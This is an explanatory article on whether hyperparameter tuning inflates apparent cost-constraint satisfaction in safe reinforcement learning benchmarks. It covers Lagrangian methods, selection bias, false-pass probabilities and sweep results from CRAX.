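# Whether task-specific tuning inflates apparent constraint satisfaction in safe reinforcement learning comparisons

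## What is being compared when safe reinforcement learning methods are benchmarked?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, which counts unwanted events such as driving into a marked danger zone. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost under a limit. Researchers compare methods for doing this on shared simulated environments, each a task with its own reward and cost. Every method also has numerical settings that someone must choose before training, and they affect how well the trained agent does. These choices, rather than the methods themselves, may explain some reports that one method is safer than another. How much they explain depends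 on what the comparisons measure.

### Reward, cost and the limit

The standard model of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A CMDP adds a cost for each step and a cost limit, d. Let R(π) stand for the expected total reward of a policy π over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish, and let C(π) stand for its expected total cost. The problem is then:

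maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Theoretical papers usually discount rewards and costs that come later in the episode. The benchmarks described below report plain sums.

In the safe reinforcement learning literature, a policy satisfies a constraint if its measured average cost is at or below a set limit. Suppose a robot earns points by reaching goals and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends in a hazard, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. Policy A drives straight at each goal, earning 30 points at a cost of 60. Policy B goes around the hazards, earning 22 points at a cost of 20. B is better because A exceeds the limit, which would rule A out even if it earned 300 points. If the limit were 60, both policies would satisfy the constraint and A would be better because it earns more. Since the limit applies only to the average, B would still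 satisfy the original constraint if its episodes cost 5, 5 and 50, even though the third costs twice the limit.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained problems of this sort as the standard for the field. They preferred them to training an agent to maximise the reward minus the cost times a fixed weight, because nobody can tell before training which weight will produce a given level of safety. Too small a weight leaves the agent unsafe, and too large a one may stop it from learning anything. For example, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of fast simulated environments, trained one agent with a weight of 1 throughout. At the easiest difficulty, it incurred a cost of about 10 per episode when steering a simple robot to goals and about 151 when the same robot had to push a block, against a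 limit of 25 in both tasks.

### How a multiplier steers the cost

Lagrangian methods let the training process find the weight. They replace the constrained problem with a single objective,

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d),

in which the weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The policy changes so as to raise this objective. Meanwhile the algorithm keeps measuring the cost and corrects the multiplier, by a rule that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write in essentially this form:

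new λ = max(0, old λ + K × (measured cost − d)).

K is a step size fixed in advance, and the maximum keeps λ from falling below zero.

Suppose K is 0.01, the limit is 25 and λ starts at 0. A measured cost of 65 raises λ to 0.4. The agent is now penalized for each hazard it enters, and its cost drops to 45. This is still above the limit, so λ rises to 0.6. A cost of exactly 25 would then leave λ unchanged, while a cost of 15 would lower it to 0.5, reducing the penalty so that the agent can enter more hazards in pursuit of reward. λ can settle only where the cost equals the limit, or at zero if the agent stays under the limit without a penalty.

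Stooke and colleagues compare this to a control system with the cost limit as its setpoint, like the target temperature on a thermostat. The multiplier adds up past violations, a method engineers call integral control, which tends to overshoot. In the example, λ peaks just as the cost reaches 25, so the cost keeps falling. Later λ will be too low, and the cost will rise past the limit again. Stooke and colleagues saw such swings, or slow settling after an overshoot, in most of the environments they tried. Once the swings die down, the cost should end up near the limit wherever the limit constrains the agent, so two quite different Lagrangian methods may report almost the same cost.

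### The methods that recur

Most of the methods build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. PPO improves the policy in small steps, clipping its objective so that a large change to the policy in a single update brings no extra gain. PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues used as a baseline for measuring new methods, is PPO with the multiplier rule above. The PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues keeps that rule and adds two terms to damp the swings, one for the present size of the violation and one for how fast the cost is rising.

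*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm, CPO, that searches at each update for the best policy within a trust region, a small neighbourhood of the current policy. It accepts only policies whose predicted cost is within the limit, and so doesn't need a slowly learned multiplier. Because the prediction is approximate, CPO only approximately guarantees that the policy's actual cost stays within the limit.

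FOCOPS, introduced in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020), solves nearly the same problem in two stages. It first finds the ideal next policy, whether or not a neural network can represent it, and then trains the network to match that policy as closely as possible. The ideal policy depends on a cost multiplier. In practice, FOCOPS adjusts this multiplier by the same feedback rule as PPO-Lagrangian and also caps its value.

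*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proposes P3O, which adds to PPO's objective a penalty that is zero as long as the estimated cost is within the limit. The weight on the penalty grows during training up to a maximum. *Saute RL* (2022) adds the remaining safety budget to the state the agent observes, so that the policy can depend on how much cost the agent may still incur. *CRPO* (2020), which uses no multiplier or penalty, takes a step that improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and a step that reduces cost when it is not.

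### Benchmarks and code

OpenAI's Safety Gym, built by Ray and colleagues, was the field's first widely shared test. It has three simulated robots: Point, a simple body that turns and drives; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, at two densities of hazards, which makes 18 environments with constraints. Nine more have no hazards and are for debugging. The layout changes at random with every episode. Each time step with an unsafe interaction counts as 1 toward the limit, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of the steps. They left the choice of limit to the person designing the system, but 25 has become a convention.

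*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the successor to Safety Gym. The new benchmark replaced software that was no longer maintained and added robots, speed-limit tasks, multi-agent tasks and tasks in which the agent sees only images. It also included a library of 16 algorithms. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty and runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor. It borrows several tasks from Safety-Gymnasium but makes most of them harder, so its scores are not comparable with those published for that benchmark.

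Researchers seldom write baselines from scratch. OmniSafe, a code library from Peking University (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), contains dozens of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including all seven methods above, with ready-to-run configurations. For instance, Tomilin and colleagues ran OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian as shipped to check one of their environments against Safety-Gymnasium.

### Hyperparameters, settings and seeds

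A hyperparameter is a number or option that someone sets before training, rather than something the agent learns. Safe reinforcement learning methods have two kinds of hyperparameters.

Shared hyperparameters belong to the underlying learning algorithm and would be present even if the task had no cost signal. The learning rate sets how large a step each update takes, and the clipping range sets how far an update can usefully move the policy. The entropy coefficient sets how strongly the agent is rewarded for varying its actions, which encourages exploration. These settings can still affect the measured cost because they change what the agent learns to do.

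Safety-specific hyperparameters control how a method responds to cost. The table lists them for the seven methods, along with each method's family in OmniSafe and the values Tomilin and colleagues used in CRAX. Primal-dual methods adjust the policy and a multiplier together.

| Method | Family in OmniSafe | Safety-specific hyperparameters (value in CRAX) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Primal-dual | Multiplier step size (3); starting multiplier (0) |
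| PID Lagrangian | Primal-dual | Strengths of the three terms (10, 0.01, 0.01); two caps; smoothing (0.95) |
| CPO | Convex optimisation | Size of the trust region, which bounds the worst violation (CPO is not in CRAX) |
| FOCOPS | Convex optimisation | Starting multiplier (0.1), its step size (1) and cap (100); weight on staying near the old policy (1.5); temperature (0.02) |
| P3O | Penalty function | Starting penalty weight (0.01); growth and shrink factors (1.1, 0.9); cap (50) |
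| Sauté RL | Altered decision process | Discount on the safety budget (0.99); penalty for overspending it (−1) |
| CRPO | Primal | Tolerance before switching to cost reduction (0) |

Settings and methods with the same name can work differently in different code bases. PPO-Lagrangian's step size in CRAX is 3, compared with 0.01 in the worked example, but CRAX applies it to cost per time step. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, that is equivalent to 0.003 per unit of episode cost. The original P3O only raises the penalty weight or holds it fixed, whereas the CRAX version can also lower it. Researchers therefore can't assume that a value that worked in one code base will suit another without checking what it multiplies.

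A setting is a choice of values for all of a method's hyperparameters, and the default setting is the one that comes with a published implementation. Defaults are often a poor fit. OmniSafe's *Case Study* attributes PPO-Lagrangian's swings in cost to the difficulty of finding good starting values and learning rates. Researchers therefore tune by trying several settings and reporting the one that did best. They may choose a separate setting for each environment (per-environment tuning) or use the same one for all of them (a cross-environment setting). The tuning budget is the number of settings they try, or the computing time they spend, before settling on the one they report.

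Chance also affects these comparisons. Training uses random numbers determined by a number called the seed, so runs with different seeds are repeated trials of the same setting. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on their eight easiest environments and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean score in either direction with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment, a common number.

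Few groups have the computing power to search widely for good settings for every method they compare. Testing ten settings for each of seven methods, with five seeds on each of Safety Gym's 18 environments, would take 6,300 training runs. Even with a fixed setting for each method, Tomilin and colleagues needed two weeks on one modern graphics processor for their main evaluation, and they estimated that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

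### Reading a results table

Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that satisfies it, regardless of reward. Among agents that satisfy it, one beats another if it does better on either reward or average cost over all of training, and no worse on the other. Their results, averaged over the 18 environments, show how much putting the constraint before reward matters. In this table, each column is scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.0, and violation measures only the cost above the limit. TRPO is an older relative of PPO.

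| Method | Reward | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |

CPO earned more than three times the reward of PPO-Lagrangian but ranks below it, because CPO's constraint violation was more than half that of agents that ignored cost. The two Lagrangian methods do not reach zero violation either, but Ray and colleagues accept an average violation within noise of zero. Without that allowance, no method in the table would pass.

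Meeting the cost limit can also be weak evidence that a method works. In CRAX, PPO meets the limit in two of the eight easiest environments without taking cost into account, so a pass in those two reflects the task rather than the method. FOCOPS passes, with a cost of 1.6, on a task in which a six-legged robot must walk with certain feet off the ground, but the agent has barely learned to walk. Its reward is 0.4, compared with 16.6 for P3O, which is also within the limit.

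Tomilin and colleagues apply the limit strictly, counting a method as safe only if its cost is below 25. In the easiest task of steering to goals, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at 24.9. PPO-Lagrangian therefore counts as safe and wins, while FOCOPS counts as unsafe, because of a difference of 0.2 per episode. This is one of only two failures for FOCOPS at this level, and PPO-Lagrangian has one, at a cost of 25.3. Both methods use feedback that steers the cost towards 25, so with ordinary noise they will finish slightly above it about as often as slightly below. A change of setting that moves the cost by a few tenths can therefore reverse the label while the agent behaves almost as before.

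## How can tuning make a method look safer than it is?

FOCOPS failed a CRAX task by 0.1 and might well have passed it with other seeds. Tuning gives a method many more chances to pass by luck. A researcher who tries ten settings measures the cost ten times and reports one result, usually a good one. The reported setting may be better than the other nine or just luckier, and a results table doesn't show which.

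### A real gain, a false pass and unequal effort

Sometimes tuning finds a setting that is better, and the gain persists no matter how many seeds are run. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a standard algorithm, DQN, on a small task called Puddle World. Each run ended with a score near −600 or −200, and more runs reached the better score, −200, with a smaller learning step. In safe reinforcement learning, a better step size for the multiplier might likewise stop the cost from swinging past the limit. The method is then safe at that setting in that environment. Calling it safe is wrong only if the setting and environment are left out, because the cost may differ in other environments or at the default setting.

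A false pass occurs when a setting's true expected cost is above the limit, but its average cost over a few seeds happens to fall below it. Across many settings, some will pass by chance in this way, and a researcher looking for a safe setting will keep them.

A method that gets more tuning trials than its rivals has more chances both to improve and to appear to satisfy the safety constraint when it doesn't. This imbalance can arise without bad faith. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, points out that people who propose an algorithm have spent months adjusting it and know it better than anyone, but haven't given the baselines the same attention. In one of the guide's examples, DQN looks much worse than a new algorithm on a lunar landing task only because DQN's default setting came from a different environment, and it improves greatly after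 retuning.

### The selection rule

Suppose a researcher tries K settings of one method and trains each with a few seeds. Let R̂(k) be the measured average reward of setting k, and Ĉ(k) its measured average cost. The usual rule for picking a setting follows from the way the field ranks agents:

among the settings with Ĉ(k) ≤ d, choose the one with the highest R̂(k).

The navigation experiments in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) used a version of this rule. Each method had 18 settings. For methods with a safety filter, a setting was eligible only if its average violation was at most 0.02 per step and it left the agent enough safe actions. The eligible settings were then ranked by regret, a measure of how much the agent loses by not yet knowing the best policy.

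R̂ and Ĉ both contain error because each is an average over a few random runs. Selection bias arises when the result used to choose a setting is also reported as its performance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a researcher who measures 100 equally good settings. Some will score above their true average by chance, and the best score will be one of those. With 1,000 settings, the best score will be higher still, though the algorithm hasn't changed. If the measured reward has a standard error of 2, the best of ten equal settings will look about 3 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 5 points better. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with describing this in 2006 as the optimizer's curse.

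Reported costs tend to be lower than the true costs because researchers report a setting only if its measured cost is low.

### The chance of a false pass

Let p be the chance that one truly unsafe setting measures as safe. The chance that it correctly measures as unsafe is 1 − p. If the researcher tries K such settings and their errors are independent, all K measure as unsafe with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

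chance of at least one false pass = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose, for illustration, that every setting has a true cost of 27, the limit is 25, and the cost varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 5. The average over three seeds has a standard error of 5/√3, or about 2.9, so the limit is 0.69 standard errors below the true cost. If the average is normally distributed, each setting has about a 24% chance of averaging below the limit and so passing. With ten settings, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.756^10, or about 94%.

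More seeds help, but ten per setting is still too few. With ten, a single setting passes about 10% of the time, and at least one of ten settings passes about 66% of the time. The researcher would need 42 seeds per setting to bring that second figure below 5%.

How far the true cost is from the limit matters even more, as the table shows for the same standard deviation of 5.

| True cost (limit 25) | One setting, 3 seeds | At least one of ten, 3 seeds | One setting, 10 seeds | At least one of ten, 10 seeds |
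|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 36% | 99% | 26% | 95% |
| 27 | 24% | 94% | 10% | 66% |
| 30 | 4% | 35% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 35 | 0.03% | 0.3% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With this much noise, luck in tuning can easily make a method slightly over the limit look safe, but not one with a true cost of 35. The result depends only on how far the true cost is above the limit, divided by the standard error, so a true cost of 26 with a standard deviation of 2.5 would give the same figures as 27 with 5.

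A standard deviation of 5 is within the range that Tomilin and colleagues' results suggest. With ten seeds, their 95% confidence interval extended about 5% of the mean either way on the steadiest tasks and about 30% on the most erratic. For a mean cost of 25, that would mean standard deviations of roughly 2 and 10. These estimates are rough because they averaged the percentages over reward and cost and over eight methods.

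### What happens when the chosen setting runs again

A false pass looks comfortably safe. In the three-seed example, the settings that pass have an average measured cost of about 23.3, although their true cost is 27.

Now suppose the researcher retrains the chosen setting with three fresh seeds. The new errors are independent of the choice, so the chance that it passes again is p, or 24%. Trying ten settings raised the chance of reporting a pass from 24% to 94%, and the rerun undoes that increase. With ten fresh seeds, the chance of passing is 10%. A setting with a true cost of 23 would pass the rerun 76% of the time with three seeds and 90% of the time with ten. A rerun therefore helps to tell a real gain from a false pass, but it can't reveal unequal tuning effort, since a well-tuned method may pass again while an untuned rival fails again.

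Some papers on constrained problems already separate tuning from evaluation. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) chose all settings using three development seeds and reported results from five others.

This problem is well known in research on safe policy improvement, which asks when a new policy can replace an existing one. A new policy is "safe" if it performs at least as well as some required level. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) considers a safety test that wrongly passes a bad policy with probability δ. If a system tests K policies on the same data and accepts any that passes, its error rate can exceed δ, though it is at most Kδ whether or not the errors are independent. The paper proposes using one fifth of the data to search for a candidate and the rest to test that candidate once. *Policy Learning with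 Abstention* (2025) also sets data aside for testing, but tests K candidates on it and allows each an error rate of only δ/K.

### Why a yes-or-no label makes it worse

Selection bias inflates a reward in proportion to the luck involved, but a little luck can reverse a safety label. If luck adds 0.2 to a method's reward, the table overstates the reward by 0.2. If the cost limit is 25, luck that lowers the cost from 25.1 to 24.9 turns a failure into a pass, and the method then outranks every rival that failed.

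This matters mainly because Lagrangian methods bring costs close to the limit. A setting whose true cost is barely above the limit of 25 passes almost half the time, and at least one of ten such settings passes about 99.9% of the time. Even a little tuning will therefore usually produce a pass. This does little harm to anyone using the method, but it makes the comparison unfair, because a rival with the same true cost and only one trial has an even chance of being reported as unsafe.

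The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) suggests choosing settings by a score that subtracts penalties for cost above the limit, frequent violations and slow decisions. Its sample code subtracts 10 points for each unit of excess cost. With that penalty alone, FOCOPS's reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 becomes 36.2, which still beats PPO-Lagrangian's 34.3, so a tiny excess no longer determines which ranks higher. The score still favours settings whose cost was underestimated by luck, because the underestimate reduces their penalty.

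### How choosing the highest reward favours underestimated costs

Settings that pass the constraint check are ranked by reward. Where risky behaviour earns more reward, the unsafe settings have the highest rewards, so any that pass by luck will rank first.

Suppose five settings have a true cost of 23 and a reward of 30, while five others have a true cost of 27 and a reward of 33. The cost has the same noise as before, each setting is run with three seeds, and the rewards are measured accurately. Each safe setting passes 76% of the time and each unsafe one 24% of the time. If the researcher picked at random from the settings that passed, the choice would be unsafe about 23% of the time. Under the usual rule, the choice is unsafe whenever at least one of the five unsafe settings passes, which happens about 75% of the time.

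The effect is weaker if the noise in the reward is large, and it disappears if risky behaviour earns nothing extra.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* describes the same problem when data are scarce. The search tends to find a policy that is predicted to perform exceptionally well and pass the safety test easily, but that fails the test on new data.

Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured a related effect in engineering design problems where a learned model stands in for a constraint that is expensive to check, such as the minimum pressure in a water network. A standard safety margin covered the model's error at about 90% of randomly chosen points, but at as few as 17% of the points the optimizer chose. The optimizer pushes up to the estimated limit and may end up where the model's estimates are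 too optimistic. They also proved that when a margin has exactly its stated coverage at random points, the share of chosen points that break the constraint can still be anything from 0 to 100%. Their errors come from a fixed model rather than from random seeds, so the 17% does not carry over to reinforcement learning. But in both cases, a measurement that is reliable for a typical candidate can be unreliable for the one selected.

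### More trials for one method than another

Unequal tuning can also make one of two equally unsafe methods look safer. Suppose both have a true cost of 27 at every setting, and the researcher tries ten settings of the new method and one of the baseline, with three seeds per setting. By the formula, the new method is reported as passing 94% of the time and the baseline 24% of the time. The new method therefore appears safe and the baseline unsafe in about 71% of such comparisons, while the reverse happens in about 1.5%.

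Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, examined a real case of this in their own software for automatically choosing machine learning models. The software reported the best of dozens of scores on the test data, while its two competitors used that data only once. It also ran for a median of 120 seconds, despite a 60-second budget. After they fixed both problems, its win rate on the datasets they reran fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Reporting the best test score accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of the drop, and most of the rest came from the extra computing time. Unequal effort may therefore distort a comparison more than picking the best of many noisy results does.

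### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 94% assumes that the ten settings have independent errors, but the errors are often correlated. Researchers may train every setting with the same seeds, so that each one gets the same easy or difficult layouts, and neighbouring settings may behave almost identically. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all ten settings would pass or fail together and the chance of a false pass would stay at 24%. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be about 68%. Zhang and Zhao found that selection inflated their software's accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, about a fifth of what a standard formula for independent errors predicted, because all the candidates were tested on the same data and much of the noise cancelled out.

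Settings also differ in their true costs, so each has its own chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass among K settings is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K), where pᵢ is the chance for setting i. If ten settings have true costs of 35 and one has a true cost of 26, the result is about 37%, nearly all of it due to the one near the limit.

The noise may not be normally distributed either. Patterson and colleagues ran DQN 250 times on a pole-balancing task with one setting. About 70% of the runs scored around 20 and the others around 250, with little in between. Costs could behave similarly. Suppose an agent's cost is 20 in 80% of runs and 55 in the rest, for a true average of 27. All three seeds will be low-cost runs 51% of the time, giving a measured cost of 20. If the costs were normally distributed with the same average and spread, the agent would pass 40% of the time. The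 three low-cost runs would also agree perfectly, so the results would show no sign of a problem. Tomilin and colleagues saw a milder version of this on two tasks, where the first three runs happened to agree and gave a narrower confidence interval than 20 seeds did. A distribution skewed the other way can make false passes rarer than the formula suggests.

### How often selection misleads in practice

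Patterson and colleagues tested how often noisy tuning leads to wrong conclusions about reward. They ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting in six small environments, which gave them a reliable ranking in each. They then simulated 10,000 papers by sampling from these runs and, for each paper, choosing the best setting for every algorithm in every environment. With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong in 7% to 54% of the simulated papers, depending on the environment. With 30 runs it was wrong in 0 to 22% of them, and with 100 runs in at most 1%.

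Other evidence is more reassuring. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven large studies of ordinary machine learning. In about 60% of runs, tuning had not discarded a better setting for a worse one, though in about 10% it ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports an experiment with 36,000 model variants in which the rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test data. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that selection bias builds up mainly while the candidates are close together and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead.

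These results concern scores and apply only partly to constraint satisfaction. If tuning inflates every method's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. But the cost limit is fixed, so lowering every method's measured cost by the same amount can still produce false claims of safety. With a limit of 25, for example, if tuning lowers every measured cost by 2, methods with a true cost between 25 and 27 will pass. The number of false claims depends on how close the settings' true costs are to the limit and how much those costs vary between settings.

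## How far do cost and reward move when a method's settings change?

CRAX provides the most detailed measurements of how much a method's cost varies between settings. Tomilin and colleagues first compared their methods at one fixed setting each, then changed one hyperparameter at a time and recorded the effect on reward and cost. Reward often changed several-fold, while the cost of most methods stayed close to the limit.

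### The ranking at fixed settings

The main comparison covers seven safe methods, with plain PPO for reference: PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian, Sauté RL, P3O, FOCOPS, CRPO, and PPO with a fixed penalty weight of 1. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps, with ten seeds, in eight environments at three levels of difficulty. The cost limit was 25 throughout. At each level of each environment, the method with the highest reward among those with a cost below this limit wins, so there are 24 wins in total.

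| Method | Wins (of 24) | Environments with cost below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO (ignores cost) | 2 | 12% |
| PID Lagrangian | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté RL | 1 | 25% |

They conclude that P3O and FOCOPS are the strongest methods, and that PPO-Lagrangian is the safest but fails to reach high rewards.

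The percentages make some methods look further apart than they are. PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded the limit in 10 of their 72 results, nine times by 1.6 or less. At the middle level of difficulty, PPO-Lagrangian passed in all eight environments and PID Lagrangian in only four, but PID Lagrangian's four failures had costs between 25.2 and 26.5. The strict limit also affects which method wins. CRPO earned more than FOCOPS on the hardest versions of Reacher Reach and Point Circle, but FOCOPS won both because CRPO's costs, 25.0 and 25.3, were over the limit. P3O won the hardest version of Spider Lift with a reward of 0.1 because no method within the limit learned the task.

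A method's pass or fail label can change without any tuning. An earlier version of the paper, which used five seeds, reported that PPO-Lagrangian failed the easiest Point Goal task with a cost of 25.1. The later version used ten seeds and reported that it passed with a cost of 24.9.

### How the sweeps worked

The initial settings for the networks, the optimizer and PPO came from Brax, a physics simulation library whose developers had tuned them for robots that only have to walk or run, with no limit on cost. Tomilin and colleagues therefore ran two sweeps, training the methods repeatedly with different settings, to find better ones and to see how much the choice matters.

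The first sweep varied five hyperparameters that the methods share: the learning rate, the entropy coefficient, the clipping range, the discount factor and GAE λ. The discount factor sets how much future rewards count, and GAE λ sets how much the algorithm relies on observed rewards rather than its own predictions when it evaluates an action. Each hyperparameter took three values while the others stayed at their starting values. This gave 11 settings per environment for PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and P3O, and nine for FOCOPS, which has no clipping range. Each run lasted 300 million steps.

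The second sweep varied the safety-specific hyperparameters of the same four methods and Sauté RL, for 500 million steps. Both sweeps used three seeds per setting and the easiest versions of three environments, all of which contain hazards. In Point Goal, a simple robot steers to goals; in Point Push, it pushes a block to them; and in Reacher Reach, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Together the sweeps took nearly 600 training runs.

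### Steady costs and changing rewards

The table gives the lowest and highest averages for each method across the settings in the first sweep.

| Method | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: cost | Point Push: reward | Point Push: cost | Reacher Reach: reward | Reacher Reach: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 31.6–37.2 | 23.3–25.0 | 4.7–81.2 | 24.6–25.1 | 11.8–117.3 | 22.8–32.0 |
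| PID Lagrangian | 30.2–37.3 | 23.9–25.1 | 4.0–81.4 | 21.1–25.2 | 11.0–110.5 | 21.8–31.4 |
| P3O | 26.2–37.4 | 24.0–25.5 | 9.8–82.1 | 24.6–25.9 | 21.4–116.4 | 22.1–49.8 |
| FOCOPS | 32.7–37.4 | 24.8–25.2 | 29.3–53.5 | 24.2–26.4 | 22.8–116.8 | 22.1–24.4 |

On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian's best setting earned 17 times as much reward as its worst, but the method's cost varied by only 0.5. Tomilin and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the limit on Point Goal and Point Push in all but one configuration. Their tables, however, contain two clear exceptions, both for PID Lagrangian. Its cost rose to 28.3 on Point Goal when they cut the strength of its response to the current violation from 10 to 1, and fell to 21.1, below the limit, on Point Push when they removed the entropy bonus.

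These results are evidence against the idea that tuning greatly inflates constraint satisfaction. If changing a method's settings rarely moves its cost by more than a unit or two, tuning can't turn a serious violation into a pass, and the method needed little tuning to get near the limit.

This happens because the multiplier adjusts in response to the cost. If a new setting helps the agent learn to push the block, the agent crosses more hazards on the way to its goals, and the multiplier grows until the cost is back near 25. The setting therefore mainly determines how much reward the agent earns at that cost.

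A separate check supports this explanation. Tomilin and colleagues trained two implementations of PPO-Lagrangian on a task in which a four-legged robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. They used their own implementation on the CRAX version of the task and OmniSafe's default implementation on the Safety-Gymnasium version. The implementations differ in network sizes, optimizer defaults and treatment of actions, and the simulators handle contact with the ground differently. After 2 million steps with ten seeds, both implementations reached a reward of about 3,000, with a cost oscillating around 25.

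Feedback can hold the cost at the limit only if the agent would otherwise exceed it, as in all three environments in the sweeps, where plain PPO had costs of about 100, 228 and 85. In four of the other five environments at the easiest level, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was between 6 and 17. The sweeps don't show how much changing a setting would move the cost in those four, though it could rise somewhat without exceeding the limit.

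A method whose cost stays steady across settings can still falsely pass by a small margin. In the first sweep, PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian and FOCOPS had 62 results on Point Goal and Point Push. Twelve had costs above 25, by no more than 1.4, and another 14 had costs that rounded to 25.0.

### Where the cost did move

Sauté RL was the most sensitive method. It has no multiplier to correct its cost, and its results depended heavily on the discount applied to the safety budget that the agent observes. The discount's starting value was 0.99.

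| Budget discount | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: cost | Point Push: reward | Point Push: cost | Reacher Reach: reward | Reacher Reach: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36.9 | 99.8 | 54.7 | 84.5 | 194.4 | 102.2 |
| 0.99 | 34.6 | 93.6 | 16.6 | 48.4 | 24.8 | 12.1 |
| 0.999 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −5.1 | 4.0 | 34.4 | 11.4 |

The discount determines how much later costs reduce the budget. At 0.95, a cost incurred 100 steps into an episode counts for only 0.6% of its value, so the agent can keep entering hazards with little effect on its budget. At 0.999, the same cost counts for about 90%. Similarly, raising the penalty for overspending from 1 to 5 on Point Push cut the cost from 48.4 to 7.6, but it also lowered the reward from 16.6 to −12.4.

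A researcher could therefore make Sauté RL meet or miss the cost limit on the two Point tasks by choosing the discount. Meeting the limit would be of little use, because every Sauté RL setting that did so on those tasks had a negative reward. A table that gave only the safe percentages would not show the negative rewards.

P3O is more worrying because tuning both raised its reward and lowered its cost. On Reacher Reach, where the cost limit is 25, its starting setting had a reward of 28.9 and a cost of 32.2. With a clipping range of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the reward was 116.4 and the cost 22.1. Six of its 11 shared settings exceeded the limit, and the one with the lowest learning rate had a cost of 49.8. A paper could therefore report that P3O meets the limit or exceeds it, depending on whether the method was tuned for this environment.

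Training time or chance may account for part of that failure. The same starting setting had a cost of 25.4 after 500 million steps in the second sweep, and 24.6 in the main comparison.

P3O's cost also depended on how fast its penalty grew. Raising the growth factor from 1.05 to 1.3 reduced the cost from 30.4 to 21.1 on Reacher Reach and from 26.2 to 22.5 on Point Push. Reward on Point Push also fell, from 63.3 to 28.8.

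Even the Lagrangian methods were less steady on Reacher Reach. PPO-Lagrangian's cost reached 32.0 without an entropy bonus, and PID Lagrangian's reached 31.4 with GAE λ at 0.9. These were isolated cases, and both settings gave less reward than the starting one, so a researcher tuning for high reward within the limit would have rejected them.

### The reversal on Point Push

At the starting settings, FOCOPS was clearly the best of the four methods on Point Push. Changing one number put it last.

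| Method | Clipping range 0.3: reward | Clipping range 0.3: cost | Clipping range 0.1: reward | Clipping range 0.1: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 24.6 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PID Lagrangian | 31.4 | 25.2 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 25.3 | 82.1 | 25.9 |
| FOCOPS (no clipping range) | 50.3 | 24.2 | – | – |

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three seeds. All three PPO-based methods improved by a similar amount, and at an intermediate value of 0.2 they earned between 67 and 75. Doubling the learning rate also put all three ahead of FOCOPS. Raising the entropy coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 did the same, increasing their reward to between 70 and 75 and reducing that of FOCOPS from 50.3 to 29.3.

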